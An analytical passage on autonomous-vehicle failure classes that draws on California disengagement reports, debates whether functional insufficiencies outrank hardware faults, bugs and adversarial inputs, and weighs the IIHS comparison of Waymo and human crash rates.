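| Perception | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Localization | 11% | 6% | 9% |

Hardware issues, which belong to the system category, made up 8% of reports in 2022 and 10% in 2023. Software issues rose from 2% to 11%. Factors outside the driving system, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre, made up about 1% of reports over the two years.

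Khan and colleagues point out that their categories generally describe functional insufficiencies and not root causes, because the reports contain too little detail. The categories therefore don't establish that wrong judgements about traffic matter far more than broken parts. A wrong prediction could come from a corrupted weight, a mistake in the training labels, or a missing goal like the one in Uber's software, and a test driver who sees the car misjudge a cyclist can't tell which.

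The companies wrote the descriptions in their own words and reused most of them, so there were only about 4% as many distinct descriptions as reports. When Khan and colleagues had a large language model sort the 2023 reports, using the 2022 ones as examples, it chose the right category for 95% of all reports but for only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher because it counts a correctly sorted description every time it recurs.

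The repetition has a large effect on the ranking. Apple submitted 9,176 of the reports, or 62%. According to Khan and colleagues, 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023 concerned prediction. That is about 3,400 of the roughly 3,500 prediction reports from all companies. Without Apple, prediction's share of the total would fall from 24% to about 2%. Prediction therefore ranks first because of Apple's reports, which reflect both how its cars drove and how the company described their driving.

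Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a different method on the 2023 reports. A program grouped 312 distinct descriptions by topic, and Ward labelled the groups by hand. Wrong predictions that led to a poor driving plan accounted for 1,926 disengagements, close to the 1,980 that Khan and colleagues counted under prediction. But both analyses used the same reports, about 1,900 of which came from Apple, so their agreement is not evidence about other companies.

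Companies also use different criteria for what to report. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and leaves out cases where nothing bad would have happened. It submitted only 375 reports in the two years, about half of which concerned control. Drivers initiated 86% of all disengagements in the study, sometimes purely out of caution. SCVNews, a local news site, notes that the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

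Earlier studies ranked the failures differently. One covered September 2014 to November 2018, when companies reported 159,840 disengagements. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, planning problems were the most common at 35%, followed by hardware and software problems at 26% and perception problems at 21%. But the researchers could use only 5,731 of the reports. They discarded about 147,000 from two companies because those reports described every driver's intervention only as "operator takeover".

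A study of more than 2,500 reports from 2021 examined more directly whether something had broken. It attributed 69% of the disengagements to insufficiencies and 14% to faults. The cause was unclear in 9%, and in the other 8% the system had correctly handed over without any hazard. The study counted a fault only if the report clearly claimed one. For faults to be as common as insufficiencies, about 40% of the disengagements attributed to insufficiencies would have to be unrecognized faults. That seems a lot, but reports would tend to leave out faults such as silent data corruption and silent training bugs.

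More recent figures give less detail about causes, and no breakdown like the one by Khan and colleagues seems to exist for 2024 or 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026) reports that companies with testing permits covered more than nine million miles in the year to 30 November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the new data to criticize Nuro, whose cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The drop could reflect worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers.

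California changed its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since 2018. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies now report, including collisions, miles driven, braking events, cars that get stuck, and system failures relevant to the driving task. The list doesn't include disengagements as such. If the department uses "system failure" as SAE does, to mean a malfunction, the new reports will capture hardware faults and some bugs. A car that misjudges a cyclist would then appear in the data only if it got stuck, hit something or braked in a way the rules cover. Malfunctions may therefore look more common relative to insufficiencies than they did in the old data, even if the cars fail in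 the same ways.

Disengagements are also a weak guide to severity. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite research in which fewer than 1% of disengagements led to a crash. In their own study of 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019, only 24% involved a disengagement. In the most typical crash, the self-driving car stopped and another vehicle then hit it. The car may have done nothing wrong in some of these crashes and braked for a phantom object in others.

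### The case for putting functional insufficiencies first

The field data can't settle the ranking, so the case for putting functional insufficiencies first rests mainly on an argument with four premises. Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware faults and use redundancy to guard against them, and coding errors have established remedies. But nobody can write a complete specification for an open road, and an insufficiency is present in every car of the same design. If all four premises are true, most of the remaining risk should come from insufficiencies.

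Crash data from human drivers provide some indirect support. Khan and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,183 US crash reports from the early 1990s, which attributed about 44% of crashes to drivers failing to notice something, 23% to bad decisions and only 3% to vehicle defects. Driving software can make the same two kinds of error, which then count as insufficiencies. But those cars had no neural networks whose weights could become corrupted, so the 3% doesn't indicate how often a driving computer will fail.

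The premise about hardware holds well for soft errors in memory, because engineers have estimates of how often they occur and error-correcting codes to deal with them. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* excludes studies of faults that affect only stored weights, because these codes typically protect the weights. The premise is harder to apply to defective logic, because nobody has a reliable fault rate for it.

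Redundancy can still help when the fault rate is unknown. If one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts data, as in the data centres, then among a million cars that each compare results from two chips, about 2,000 would have one bad chip and about one would have two. The comparison should expose most errors in the cars with one bad chip. In a car with two, an error would escape notice only if both chips gave the same wrong answer at the same moment. The calculation assumes that defects occur independently, which may be false if both chips come from a faulty batch. It also doesn't apply to cars with only one chip.

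Established remedies for coding errors, such as code review and testing, work best on conventional software. Participants in the Swedish workshops pointed out that ISO 26262 calls for complete test coverage and that nobody knew what this would mean for a neural network. A mistake in the labels or the loss function can pass every code test and surface later, when a test driver reports that the system failed to detect an object.

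Counting silent training bugs as insufficiencies, because the network performs poorly and nothing has visibly broken, would support the ranking but would also put insufficiencies first partly by definition. The distinction between bugs and insufficiencies also matters in practice, because wrong labels may be quick and cheap to correct once found, while a real sensor limit may require new hardware.

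One automotive architect in Borg and colleagues' survey doubted that the huge number of possible inputs would be the main difficulty, because self-driving cars would have to stay within "guard rails" anyway. Such limits don't require a complete list of what might happen on open roads, which few people think is possible.

The Waymo recalls also make this premise a weaker explanation for the failures on record. Regulators know about school buses and closed lanes, and traffic rules cover both. Waymo's cars failed in these situations because of wrong priorities and poor recognition, so a longer list of possible situations might not have helped. These failures were still functional insufficiencies, so the recalls support the ranking but cast doubt on one of the reasons for it.

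The final premise, that every car shares the same insufficiency, makes it much more likely that several cars will fail together. Three Waymo taxis entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame in November. If each car independently misjudged one closure in 100, three in a row would misjudge the same closure about once in a million times. With the same software and the same cones, all three could fail nearly as often as one does, about once in 100.

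This also answers a question raised at the Swedish workshops about whether engineers could treat a network's mistakes as hardware failures and apply the numerical targets in ISO 26262. They could set a target for the average rate of mistakes, but the calculations for redundant hardware would be wrong, because a second copy of the network would usually make the same mistake.

However, the cars in a fleet share bugs and any chip design mistakes as well as insufficiencies, so the premise separates insufficiencies from random hardware faults but not from bugs. Shared failures also have an advantage, because the company learns about a problem in all of its cars when one fails, and may be able to repair the whole fleet with a single update.

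The argument is convincing for random faults in well-protected hardware, but much less so for bugs, especially those in training. To test it fairly, investigators would need to trace a random sample of failures to their root causes, including failures that look like ordinary mistakes by the network. None of the disengagement studies did this.

### Attacks and the missing crash

There seems to be no public record of a road crash caused by an adversarial input. Khan and colleagues divided their categories into 38 more specific causes, and attacks are not among them. This fits the slightly lower rating attacks received in the Swedish survey.

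A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if investigators can recognize them. SCVNews reports that California had received 789 collision reports by 31 January 2025. If none of them mentioned an adversarial input and investigators always recognized such attacks, then by the rule of three, attacks would have caused less than about 0.4% of crashes. But if investigators recognized only one attack in ten, there would be a 5% chance that they missed every one even if attacks had caused 28 of the crashes.

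Nobody knows how often such attacks are recognized. The rate may be low, because someone can remove a sticker before the police arrive, and the car's log would show only a misread sign. But a sticker left in place would probably fool several cars running the same software, and a company that investigated a cluster of errors at one junction might well find it.

Even a reliable count of zero would only cover the attacks that people have tried so far. Attackers, unlike the weather, can choose new methods, and a larger fleet gives them more targets. The record gives good reason to rank adversarial inputs below accidental failures by frequency, but it is much weaker evidence of how severe a successful attack would be or how many cars it would affect.

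### Driverless and human crash rates

A ranking of failure classes does not measure how dangerous the cars are overall. The most useful recent comparison with human drivers is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, researchers compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

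TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes. A count of that size could easily vary by a quarter in either direction by chance, which is far too little to explain the gap.

The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 76% fewer in Phoenix. Their rate in Austin was 4% above the human one, though IIHS warned that it had relatively little data from that city. The variation may come from differences in the streets, the weather, the human drivers or how long Waymo had operated in each place.

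Critics focus on the data. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Self-driving companies have to report minor incidents that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so the IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes were comparable to those in the human data. They estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were comparable.

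That judgement strongly affects the result, but only a large error in it would reverse the result. If the true share were 44% and the same correction applied to Waymo, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56 crashes per million miles, still 37% below the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if the share were about 70%.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that developers can justify the remaining risk under ISO 21448 by showing that it is no greater than with a competent human driver. But the IIHS comparison includes people who were drunk, ill or half asleep. Such impairments accounted for about 14% of crashes in the crash reports from the early 1990s. Removing that share lowers the human rate to about 3.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 63% lower than that. This correction is rough because the 14%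 figure is old and the calculation doesn't account for the miles that impaired drivers covered.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's own figure from September, which is a larger advantage than IIHS found. The two results don't conflict, since serious crashes are a narrower group than crashes with injuries, but Waymo has the most to gain from its figure. IIHS could calculate Waymo's rate only because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't have to disclose theirs, so outsiders can't easily make the same comparison for them.

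Crash rates can also fall while the number of crashes rises. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, although the newspaper found that the rate per mile was falling. A lower rate is better for passengers, but a city's emergency services still have to deal with more crashes.

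None of these figures can be broken down by failure class. Waymo's 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles include those that other drivers caused, as well as any caused by hardware faults, bugs, wrong rules, poor sensing or edge cases. For the cars and conditions in the study, the overall rate is an upper limit for each class. Hardware faults, for example, can't have caused more than 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, and almost certainly caused far fewer. Deaths are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to give a useful limit.

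Some failures that affect many cars don't appear in crash rates. CBS News lists a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's taxis shut down. Stopped taxis are a nuisance for most people but could be serious for anyone waiting for an ambulance stuck behind them. California's freeway ban also followed incidents without a collision or an injury. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the state's reason as "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The regulator gave more weight to a recurring failure across the fleet than to the absence of injuries so far, even though Waymo's overall crash rate was well below human drivers'.
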